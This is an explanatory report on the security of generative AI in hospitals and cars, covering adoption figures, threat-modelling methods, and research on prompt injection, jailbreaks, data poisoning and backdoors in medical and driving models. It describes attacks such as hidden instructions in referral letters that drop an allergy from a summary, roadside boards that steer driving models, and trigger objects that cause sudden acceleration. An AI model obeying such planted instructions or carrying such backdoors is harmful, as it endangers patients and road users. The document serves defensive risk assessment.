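# Security of generative AI in healthcare and automotive safety-critical systems

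## Generative models in hospitals and cars, and how they can be attacked

A generative model is software that produces text, images, speech or sequences of actions, whereas most earlier machine learning produced a label or a score. The best-known kind is the large language model, which writes text one fragment at a time and can be trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video along with text and responds in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and text and outputs actions, such as the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. Hospitals and carmakers have adopted these models at different speeds, but in both industries a wrong output can injure someone. Securing such a system means keeping it working and its data private when someone attacks it.

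### What is in service

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. In results weighted to represent all US hospitals, 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was ambient documentation (73%), in which a product records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. Fewer hospitals generated discharge summaries (34%), summarised charts for nurses changing shift (33%) or ran a chatbot for patients (32%). These figures include hospitals reporting any use, so a hospital where only one department uses a tool may count the same as one that uses it throughout. The figures are also a year old and have probably risen since.

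According to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*, the note-taking company Abridge supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, and Cleveland Clinic used a rival product from Ambience Healthcare in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in its first year. Other hospitals are still at the pilot stage. At a Brooklyn hospital described in PYMNTS's *Doctors Stop Typing as AI Takes Over the Chart*, 50 physicians are trying a note-taker, which they used in about 900 encounters between May and September 2026.

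The products are also moving beyond notes. In *The doctor's AI will see you now*, from The Infinite Loop by Nebius, Abridge's chief executive says its software can listen for a doctor's orders and place prescriptions or requests for X-rays. He is describing his own product, but this shift matters for security because a bad order, unlike a bad sentence in a draft, can take effect.

Patients have their own generative AI tools. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reports three launches in January 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Amazon One Medical's Health AI assistant. All three can use a person's health information.

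Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals use AI to help interpret medical images, but they group this use with predictive AI. A tool that flags a suspected bleed on a scan, for example, returns a label, which doesn't require a generative model. VLMs that draft reports or answer open questions about scans or surgical videos are mostly still in research and trials.

Carmakers first used generative models in voice assistants. Mercedes-Benz tried ChatGPT in a US test programme in 2023, Volkswagen added it to its IDA assistant in 2024, and Tesla put xAI's Grok into its cars in 2025. These assistants answer questions and, in some cars, set the navigation or cabin temperature. Driving models are harder to classify, because many driver-assistance systems on the road use neural networks to recognise objects and plan a path, but their makers publish little about how. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker,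 began shipping what it calls a VLA driver model in 2025. Waymo's EMMA and Wayve's LINGO-2, both from 2024, were research models, and NVIDIA has released its Alpamayo driving models for developers to build on.

### From input to effect

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sketches an assistant inside a hospital's record system that helps physicians discharge patients by drafting discharge instructions and preparing medication changes. A physician's request goes first to ordinary software, which adds the system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the vendor. Someone with a stolen login, or a curious employee, can type anything into the request.

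The software then gathers a transcript of the bedside conversation, the medication list, earlier notes, and letters and PDFs from other clinics. It searches this material and puts the results directly into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add text to one of these documents can therefore get it to the model without logging in to the software. That includes a patient who writes through the hospital's portal, a criminal who controls a referring clinic's mailbox and, in principle, anyone speaking within range of the microphone.

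The model itself usually comes from outside the hospital. Among hospitals using generative AI, Richwine and colleagues found that 85% had models from third parties and 61% had models from the vendor of their record system (many had both). An attacker can tamper with a model before the hospital receives it, or probe it from outside with queries. The model produces a draft and sometimes also a tool call, a structured request to another program to change the medication list or book a referral. Goh and colleagues recommend that a clinician approve every change before it takes effect. If the clinician approves without reading closely, manipulated text enters the record, where the next assistant will retrieve it as part of the patient's history. Attackers can also use conventional methods to steal transcripts and recordings from the servers that store them.

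Suppose a car with a VLA is approaching roadworks. Its cameras supply images, and software adds the car's speed, the route and perhaps a passenger's spoken request. Anyone can put a printed board where the cameras will capture it. Map data comes from servers, and speech can come from anyone in the cabin. The model outputs a path, in some designs with a line of text explaining it. Control software then turns the path into steering and braking, ideally after conventional checks for obstacles. An attacker already inside the car's internal network could interfere at this stage without touching the model. As the car moves, the cameras record the scene from a new position, so one error affects the inputs that follow. Nobody approves each path in advance, so a supervising driver can only take over once the car has begun to act.

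The two flows have the same weak points. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers on generative systems by what they can control.

| What the attacker controls | Hospital assistant | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text or clinical notes that a developer trains on | Driving footage or its labels |
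| The model | An altered open model that a vendor adapts | An altered model file in a software update |
| Material the model takes in during use | A referral letter, PDF or portal message | A road sign, billboard or map entry |
| Queries | A login to the assistant | The cabin microphone or a linked phone app |

### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

Software joins the vendor's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence, then splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. This computation does not reserve separate parts of the sequence for instructions and for other content. Developers insert markers between the parts and train models to give the vendor's words more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the training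 makes a model likely to follow the right party's instructions without guaranteeing it. A VLM converts images into the same kind of sequence, so writing inside a picture can also act as an instruction.

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which someone types part of a database command into a web form, careless software pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command first and passing the form entry separately, so that the database treats the entry as a value whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this defence does not carry over to language models, because they only predict the next token and do not keep commands and values apart. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt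 injection as completely as SQL injection. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, add that models pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt. The model then has to infer the instruction from the data, so strictly separating the two would remove part of what makes it useful.

A generative model in a hospital or car should act on some of the instructions in its input and ignore others. A summary of a referral letter must include the letter's instruction to stop a blood thinner before surgery, and a car has to obey a temporary sign that sends traffic into the other lane. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and with what authority, which often can't be determined from the words or pixels alone.

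Zhu and colleagues review the usual software controls and find each inadequate for generative models. Antivirus tools and block-lists look for known patterns, but an attack in plain language can be reworded or translated in too many ways to list. Sandboxing isolates a program, but a discharge assistant needs access to the patient record to be useful. Patching is harder than in ordinary software because a model's abilities are entangled in its parameters, so fixing one behaviour may disrupt others.

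Zhu and colleagues expected that developers would typically find it difficult or impossible to limit what an assistant can access, because users' requests are so open-ended. David C relies mainly on such limits, enforced by ordinary code outside the model. He seems closer to right for hospitals and cars. A discharge assistant, for example, needs only one patient's record and a handful of functions, which a hospital can list in advance. Restricting access caps the damage but doesn't supply the missing boundary, so an attacker could still manipulate the assistant's summary of that record.

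### The kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a system (availability), make it produce the attacker's preferred output (integrity), learn something secret (privacy) or bypass its restrictions (misuse). One technique can serve several goals. They also distinguish attacks on training from attacks on a model in use, and attacks made with access to the model's internal parameters (white-box) from those made without it (black-box).

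*Prompt injection* is input that a model treats as instructions but that the operator meant as data. It is direct when the user supplies it and indirect when it arrives in a document, image, web page or road scene. The user is often the victim of indirect injection. A sentence planted in a referral letter could cause a hospital's AI assistant to omit an allergy from its summary. Text on a roadside board could lead a VLA to treat a closed lane as open.

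A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to obtain output that the model's safeguards should block. Goh and colleagues describe a user who presents a request as fiction or teaching material to get unsafe medical advice. A driver might try the same on a voice assistant to learn how to defeat the car's attention monitor.

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model err, and the alteration may be meaningless to a person. With white-box access, an attacker can calculate which small pixel changes shift the output most. Faint noise added to a skin photograph could make a VLM describe a malignant mole as harmless, and a printed patch on a stop sign could make a driving model miss it. Vassilev and colleagues cite vision systems that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs, and autonomous vehicles that swerved into the oncoming lane. Those were predictive systems, and the NIST index lists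 this attack, under the name evasion, only for predictive AI. But a VLA also takes in camera images, so both halves of the taxonomy are relevant when assessing one.

*Data poisoning* means planting false or malicious examples in the data used to train or fine-tune a model. For example, invented articles about a drug's safety could lead a clinical chatbot to recommend it wrongly, and mislabelled footage could train a driving model to treat a certain barrier as open road. *Model poisoning* means changing a model's parameters directly and then distributing the altered model.

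A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers usually install one by poisoning. A report-writing model might label any scan normal if it has a small mark in one corner, or a driving model might speed up behind any vehicle with a particular sticker. Goh and colleagues stress that such a model can look identical to a clean one under standard tests, as would be expected if the tests never include the trigger.

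*Extraction of training data* recovers records that a model has memorised. In one common method, the attacker supplies the opening of a record and lets the model continue. A model fine-tuned on clinical notes might follow a patient's name with a diagnosis, and an assistant trained on drivers' conversations might reproduce a home address. Membership inference tries only to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. Both attacks differ from tricking a model into revealing a document in its current input, which requires no memorisation.

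*Model theft* is copying a model or its internal details, either by stealing the file or by sending many queries and learning from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have worked out some internal dimensions of commercial language models through queries alone; with queries, an attacker can hope to rebuild a model that behaves similarly, but not an exact copy. A competitor could use queries to imitate a hospital's report-drafting model, and a thief could try to extract a driving model from a scrapped car's computer. Besides the financial harm, a copy lets an attacker prepare white-box attacks in private and then try them on the original.

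*Overload* attacks exhaust a system's computing capacity or delay its answers. Goh and colleagues imagine someone who repeatedly requests an excessively detailed report on the same scan until other users lose service. A car can tolerate less delay, since an input that makes a driving model reason at length could make it produce a path too late to use.

### Attack or ordinary error

A generative model may omit an allergy from a discharge summary because someone planted text in a letter it read, or because it left the allergy out by mistake. The danger to the patient is the same in both cases. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses intent to distinguish safety failures, which cause unintended harm, from security failures, which involve an adversary. NIST's taxonomy likewise excludes inaccuracy that no attacker caused.

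Lin and colleagues use an example from networking to explain why accidental faults and deliberate attacks need different tools. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals damage from random noise on the line. An attacker can alter the message and recompute the checksum, so engineers protect against deliberate changes with a code that depends on a secret key. Error rates have the same limitation. If a summariser drops one allergy in ten thousand ordinary letters, a hospital can use that rate to predict errors in ordinary letters, but can infer almost nothing from it about a letter written to cause the omission, because an attacker looks for the rare failing case and then repeats it.

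Much of the public worry about medical chatbots concerns error. TechTarget reports that ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026 because they can give false, misleading or biased answers, none of which requires an attacker. Errors and attacks do overlap. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can reveal private data even when nobody is trying to extract it, and Lin and colleagues note that a known weakness becomes a security problem once someone decides to exploit it. When a model produces a wrong summary or driving path, investigators can seldom determine the cause from the output alone. They need the exact input that the model received, including the retrieved letters or camera frames.

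## Rating the threats before deployment

Hospitals and carmakers cannot give every kind of attack equal attention, so security teams build a threat model, a written account of how one system works, what an attacker could do to it and how much each attack matters. The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), by the US research organisation MITRE and the industry consortium MDIC, organises this work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job.

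The team starts by diagramming the system and tracing how data moves through it. The team then marks each trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component. In the discharge assistant that Goh and colleagues sketch, letters from other clinics, portal messages and the bedside recording all cross a trust boundary on the way to the model.

At each point the team then looks for what can go wrong. A common checklist is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (falsely denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Prompt injection fits more than one of these categories. Planting a sentence in a referral letter is tampering, but it also lets the person who planted it direct the assistant, which is elevation of privilege. A team that files it only under tampering may search for altered documents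 and miss an instruction that the sender wrote into the original letter. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, which a team can use to check for gaps, though it does not rank them by danger.

A threat model should also state its assumptions. In guidance from February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that device makers assume hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter, drop and replay traffic. A similar assumption for a generative model is that an attacker can write any text in any document from outside.

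### The car industry's method

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, came out in August 2021. Its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) begins with an *item*, a component or group of components that performs a vehicle function. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023), the team first describes the item's boundary, functions, main parts and security assumptions. The paper illustrates the later steps with a car's brakes.

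The team lists the item's *assets*, such as the messages that operate the brakes. For each asset, it considers a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability and describes the *damage scenario* that could result. If someone corrupts the brake messages, the car might brake fully at high speed and collide with another vehicle. A *threat scenario* describes the cause, which in this example is an attacker sending forged messages to the brake controller. One threat scenario can lead to several damage scenarios, and several threat scenarios can lead to the same damage scenario.

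An *attack path* is the series of actions that brings about a threat scenario. Analysts often work backwards from the attacker's goal, drawing a tree of alternative routes and necessary steps. They can also work forwards from known weaknesses.

Next comes the feasibility of each path. Analysts may judge it by how remotely the attacker can operate, use a general vulnerability score, or add up points for the effort involved. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the example points from the standard's non-binding part:

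| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day 0, under a week 1, under a month 4, under six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult or none 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

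A low point total means an easy attack. Feasibility is high from 0 to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24 and very low at 25 or more. If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the scenario gets the rating of the easiest path.

The team also rates the impact of each damage scenario on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe. It does this separately for safety, money, privacy and the vehicle's operation. A matrix then combines impact with feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5:

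| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Finally, the team chooses a treatment for the risk. It can avoid the risk by removing the source, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it through a contract or insurance, or accept it. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the standard also recommends a cybersecurity case, in which the team argues that the item is secure and supports the argument with its documents from the earlier steps.

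Abouelnaga and Jakobs point out that the standard prescribes these steps but leaves open what the levels mean and how to assign them. Two competent teams can therefore follow it and rate the same attack differently.

### The medical-device method

Medical device makers already had a safety method, ISO 14971, which estimates risk from the severity of a harm and its probability. Engineers can estimate from test data how often a pump's valve will stick, but nobody has comparable data on whether someone will tamper with a referral letter next year. The FDA holds that neither historical data nor modelling can supply the probability of such tampering.

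FDA therefore has manufacturers rate exploitability, meaning how readily someone could use a weakness. In 2016 guidance for devices already on the market, FDA combined exploitability with the severity of patient harm to decide whether a risk was controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled. A manufacturer without data on probability could assume a reasonable worst case or set the probability to one, but FDA preferred a scoring tool such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Abouelnaga and Jakobs give the CVSS formula for exploitability:

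E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V reflects how remotely the attacker can operate, C how complex the attack is, P what privileges it requires, and U whether another person has to take part. Each is a number below one that gets smaller as the attack gets harder. CVSS was designed for company IT and reflects clinical settings poorly, so MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* adds structured questions and medical examples for the analyst.

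For devices not yet on sale, the 2026 guidance lets the manufacturer either assume the worst case and build controls to match, or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life.

The two industries' methods are more alike than their vocabulary suggests, because the car method's feasibility points also measure effort rather than probability. They differ more in what they count as harm. Privacy is one of the four impact categories for cars, but the 2016 guidance excludes loss of confidential information from patient harm, though it still advises manufacturers to protect that information. A hospital that rated only patient harm would therefore not rate a leak of bedside transcripts. MITRE and MDIC report that AAMI TIR57, an industry guide, recommends a separate security assessment so that harms unrelated to safety still get attention.

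MITRE and MDIC list almost the same treatments as the car standard: eliminate, mitigate, accept or transfer. They are most worried about silent transfer, in which a manufacturer leaves a risk with its customers without telling them. Their example is a manufacturer advising a hospital that it must install a device "on a secure network". The manufacturer of a generative product can do the same with a line in the manual that makes clinicians responsible for reviewing every draft. The clinicians then carry the risk without knowing which letters the assistant read or what a manipulated summary might leave out.

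### Who would attack, and why

Ratings under ISO/SAE 21434 are based only on what is technically possible, not on the intruder or the motive, as the testing company UL notes. Yet the points depend on who is attacking, because a supplier's engineer already has knowledge that would take a stranger months to get. An earlier vehicle-security project, EVITA, starts from the attacker's goals instead, and Abouelnaga and Jakobs list its motives. Those motives cover most of the attackers below, although applying them to the hospital cases is an extrapolation.

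Criminals seeking money usually work from outside, using a stolen login, a hijacked clinic mailbox or access to a vendor's server. They could sell a hospital's records or demand a ransom to restore service. EVITA's example for cars is insurance fraud, in which someone interferes with another car's brakes or steering to cause a crash.

Insiders already have access. A ward clerk can ask the assistant about a neighbour, and a vendor's engineer may be able to change the system prompt for every customer at once. A workshop technician can connect directly to a car's internal network. Their reasons could be money, a grievance or curiosity.

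Vandals have the least access. They can send a portal message, or use a printer and a public road, and they gain amusement or a reputation.

A state can pay for months of work, several experts and custom equipment, so a high points total is less of an obstacle. It might want one official's medical history or movements, or the ability to disrupt many hospitals or vehicles during a conflict. It could also plant a backdoor in a model and leave it unused for years.

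Patients and drivers may attack the systems that serve them. A patient who wants an opioid prescription, or a note to support an insurance claim, can attack the system through a document they hand over or by speaking near the microphone. A driver may want to defeat the attention monitor, and has an unlimited window of opportunity because the car is in their garage every night. Attacks can also target other road users. In one of EVITA's cases, the attacker falsifies speed limits to slow the vehicles behind.

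### Two worked examples

Both examples use the car standard's points and matrix so that their results can be compared. The ratings are illustrative, depend on assumptions about the attacker and the system, and cover only safety.

In the hospital, the item is the discharge assistant and the asset is the integrity of its summary. An attacker who controls a referring clinic's mailbox sends a letter containing text that a person won't notice but the software will extract. The software retrieves the letter, and the model treats the text as an instruction and leaves a penicillin allergy out of the summary. The physician approves the draft and prescribes penicillin. The damage scenario is a life-threatening reaction. Goh and colleagues infer that this route is possible, based on attacks on applications that read web pages and email.

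In the automotive example, the item is an automated driving function that uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and the asset is the integrity of the planned path. An attacker puts a printed board beside roadworks. The model treats it as a genuine direction and plans a path into the closed lane, and the conventional obstacle check reacts too late to protect a worker there.

| | Hidden instruction in a letter | Printed roadside sign |
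|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a week to try wordings on similar models: 1 | Under a month, because distance, angle and light vary: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted, covering which documents the assistant reads: 3 | Confidential, covering how the carmaker's model handles text: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate, since the letter must enter the right record: 4 | Easy, on a public road: 1 |
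| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 11, high | 18, medium |
| Impact | Severe | Severe |
| **Illustrative risk value** | **5** | **4** |

Under the medical-device method, the letter is an uncontrolled risk, at least until the hospital can show that physicians notice the missing allergy. A hospital can use this method even if regulators don't class the assistant as a device.

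The hospital could avoid the risk by keeping outside letters away from the assistant, but the assistant would be much less useful. It could instead have ordinary software copy the allergy list from the record into every draft. The attack would be just as feasible, but if the team rated the remaining harm as moderate, the risk value would fall from 5 to 3. The FDA asks for scores from before and after such controls. A carmaker has fewer options, because it can't clear the roads of printed boards and its cars have to obey genuine temporary signs. It has to reduce the risk, for instance with a separate check that rejects any path through a line of cones.

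The sign's rating depends heavily on the guess that the design takes four weeks. If it takes five, elapsed time goes from 4 points to 17, feasibility drops to very low and the risk value falls to 2. If someone publishes a design that works on this carmaker's cars, a layman can copy it in a day, making the total 1 point and the risk value 5. MITRE and MDIC warn that people can manipulate scores in bad faith to get below a threshold, and they advise against accepting a risk on its score alone. With jumps this large, honest but optimistic estimates could also push a score below the threshold. A reviewer should ask for the reason behind each number and recalculate with the next level up and down.

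### Where the scores break down

The feasibility tables suit attacks that work every time once the attacker has prepared them. A generative model may follow a planted sentence on one run and ignore it on the next, and none of the five factors accounts for this variation. A low success rate offers little protection when attempts take little effort. If each letter worked 2% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 50 would have a 64% chance of at least one success. A roadside board gives the attacker another attempt with every car that passes.

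A measured attack success rate is good evidence of exploitability, provided the team also estimates how many attempts an attacker could make before anyone noticed. It cannot replace the missing probability that someone will attack, because it measures only how often attacks succeed once attempted.

The scores also handle human oversight crudely. In CVSS, the factor U drops from 0.85 to 0.62 when another person must take part. This lowers exploitability by 27% whether that person clicks a link or checks a discharge summary line by line. EVITA rates controllability separately, from accidents that an average driver could avoid to accidents that nobody could. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk* finds that this factor remains optional across TARA methods. It also notes that a person can probably control an attack on a car with level 3 automation, in which a driver must be ready to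 take over, while cars at levels 4 and 5 must handle the attack without a driver's help. The same sign and the same model may therefore need a higher rating in a robotaxi than in a car with a driver.

Threat ratings can also understate the harm from a flaw shared by a whole fleet or hospital chain. The car standard's impact scale stops at severe, so one death and a hundred deaths can get the same rating. EVITA, by contrast, gives its highest safety score only to life-threatening injuries in multiple vehicles. FDA noted in 2016 that one vulnerability could affect a manufacturer's entire product range. Its more recent guidance, as the regulatory-affairs society RAPS reports, describes bedside monitors all restarting at once, with too few staff to watch every patient in the meantime. Submissions to FDA should now include a "multi-patient harm view" of the system's design, according to 24x7 Magazine.

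Hospitals that buy the same assistant may run the same model, as may all cars of one type, so an attacker's wording that works on one system will probably work on others. A second copy of the model is a poor safeguard because the same text could mislead it too. The team should list a widespread attack as a separate entry. In the hospital example, an attacker could change the template a regional laboratory uses for all its reports, which would put the planted text in thousands of records.

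Ratings also go out of date. FDA expects exploitability to rise over a device's life, reasoning that attackers will probably become better able to exploit a weakness that a penetration tester can exploit today. With generative models this can happen quickly, because a phrase that works as an attack is easy to share and needs no special equipment. A vendor can also replace the model, which might make an attack harder or easier. Each entry therefore needs a date, a model version and a list of events that require a new rating, such as a model update, a new source of documents or a published attack. Software may reduce the work of re-rating. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents a tool, DefenseWeaver, that scores attack methods on the five feasibility factors and rates their impact. A year without incidents is no reason to lower a rating. MITRE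 and MDIC caution that a lack of known compromises is not evidence that a system is secure.

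## Checking a model and its training data for tampering

Both worked ratings assumed that the developer built the model in good faith and that nobody has altered it since. A buyer has to check that assumption, since ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. Someone can tamper with a model during pretraining on general text, during fine-tuning for a clinical or driving task, through the documents it retrieves, or by altering the file the buyer downloads.

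### Where tampering enters

Pretraining gives a language model its general knowledge, mostly from public web pages that an automated crawler collects. To tamper with this data, an attacker only has to publish pages where the crawler will find them. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, simulated such an attack. The centre describes hiding false articles in a web page's code, where a crawler can find them but readers can't see them. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A buyer can ask the developer which sources it used, when it collected them and how it filtered them, but will rarely get to see the text itself.

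Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. It adds that few people have studied how practical such an attack would be. A hospital that fine-tunes on its own notes can inspect them. If a vendor did the fine-tuning, the hospital can ask who wrote the examples and who could change them.

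Retrieved documents affect a model's output without changing its parameters. If someone changes a dose in a hospital's guideline library, the assistant can repeat the wrong dose the same day. The hospital usually controls this library, so it can limit who may edit it, log every change and compare its copies with the published guidelines. Deleting the false document also stops the attack, whereas deleting poisoned training data does not repair a model already trained on it.

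Privacy rules push many hospitals to download open models and run them on their own computers. Goh and colleagues single out Hugging Face, the largest public library of such models, which suffered a break-in in July 2026. Anyone can alter an open model and upload the result under a plausible name. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports planting false biomedical facts in a model by changing only 1.1% of its parameters, a method checked on 1,025 such facts. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A buyer can catch a crude version of this attack by comparing the downloaded file with the one on the original developer's site.

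### How much poison a large corpus needs

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used for pretraining. According to TechSpot, they picked 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with this misinformation, then lowered the percentage to look for a safe level.

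Even with misinformation in just 0.001% of training tokens, the models were more likely to make medical errors, and TechSpot reports that over 7% of their answers contained incorrect information. The attack had no trigger, so any patient or doctor who asked about an affected topic could get a false answer. At the higher doses of misinformation, the models also produced more harmful answers on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted. Yet the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks.

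Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training corpus or only a certain number of documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw far more clean text than the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by clean text.

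The two findings imply very different amounts of poison for a corpus of one trillion tokens. A share of 0.001% is 10 million tokens. The poisoned documents in the Souly study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens.

| | Share of 0.001% | Fixed count of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tokens in a one-trillion-token corpus | 10 million | 420,000 |
| Documents of 1,680 tokens | About 5,950 | 250 |
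| Share of the corpus | 0.001% | 0.000042% |
| Poisoned tokens if the corpus grows to ten trillion | 100 million | 420,000 |

The fixed count is about 24 times smaller than the proportional count at one trillion training tokens and 240 times smaller at ten trillion. Even the proportional count is cheap to produce. TechSpot quotes an estimate from Alber and colleagues that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing under $100 to generate.

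Making a model recommend the wrong drug may take more than 250 articles. Producing gibberish after a rare phrase is a simple behaviour, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. A false claim about a common drug has to compete with all the accurate text about that drug, and a larger corpus may contain more of that text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more examples. Their largest corpus held 260 billion tokens, so applying their result to one trillion is an extrapolation. Still, a tiny percentage of suspicious text in the corpus doesn't show that a model is safe, so the buyer should also ask the developer for the number of suspicious documents.

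Alber and colleagues also offer a defence that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. Software picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks them up in a knowledge graph (a database of accepted relationships, such as which drug treats which disease), and flags statements that the graph doesn't support. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, so the two figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in a hospital where harmful answers are rarer than in the test. The method also checks only what an answer states, so it would have trouble with a discharge summary that leaves out an allergy but is otherwise true.

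### Poisoned fine-tuning on clinical tasks

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested tampering in a setting closer to patient care. They had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public set of de-identified intensive-care records, then used 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. The poisoned examples taught models to advise against COVID-19 vaccination, add a dangerous drug combination, or order unnecessary scans, each time with a plausible reason. The table shows how often two of the models recommended each item for the test patients.

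| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Both models date from 2024. In the study, newer models were no harder to poison than older ones, and Llama 3.3 was easier to poison than the Llama 2 models.

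Yang and colleagues also attacked models without retraining them, by adding a malicious instruction to the system prompt, which the user never sees. The rate at which GPT-4o recommended vaccines fell from 88% to 6%, and the rate at which it recommended dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 61%. Inspecting the model file would not detect this attack, because the attack does not alter the file. Yang and colleagues recommend letting users see every prompt. A hospital can at least require the vendor to disclose the full system prompt and report each change to it.

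Their fine-tuning attack needed much more poisoned data than the results from pretraining would suggest. Harmful recommendations generally became more frequent as the poisoned share of the examples rose, and those for CT scans and X-rays levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. By contrast, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This is probably because a model can learn a triggered response alongside normal behaviour, whereas without a trigger, each clean example about vaccination contradicts the poisoned ones. An attacker who can add only a few examples to a hospital's fine-tuning set would therefore do better with a backdoor, which is also harder for the hospital to find.

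Exam-style benchmarks were again of little use for detecting the poisoning. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.8% after clean fine-tuning on the drug task and 80.2% after poisoned fine-tuning. Some differences were larger, such as on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, where the same pair scored 67.7% and 61.2%, a gap too large to be explained by chance alone. But a buyer normally has only the model on offer, without the clean version that the researchers had for comparison.

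### Backdoors in driving models

In a driving model, an attacker can use an ordinary object as the trigger. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) assumed that a carmaker buys its vision-language model from a dishonest supplier who has full access to the parameters. They used image-editing software to add a trigger object to road photographs and rewrote the matching answers to recommend a dangerous manoeuvre. They then trained the model on each altered photograph together with its original, so that it learned to react to the object and otherwise behave normally.

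Researchers tested traffic cones, footballs, balloons, roses and fire hydrants as backdoor triggers on two vision-language models (VLMs). When a pedestrian held a red balloon, the backdoored model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of cases, and the rate of false activations was 0.3%. The models gave written driving decisions in response to images, so these figures don't measure how often a car with a separate obstacle check would hit someone.

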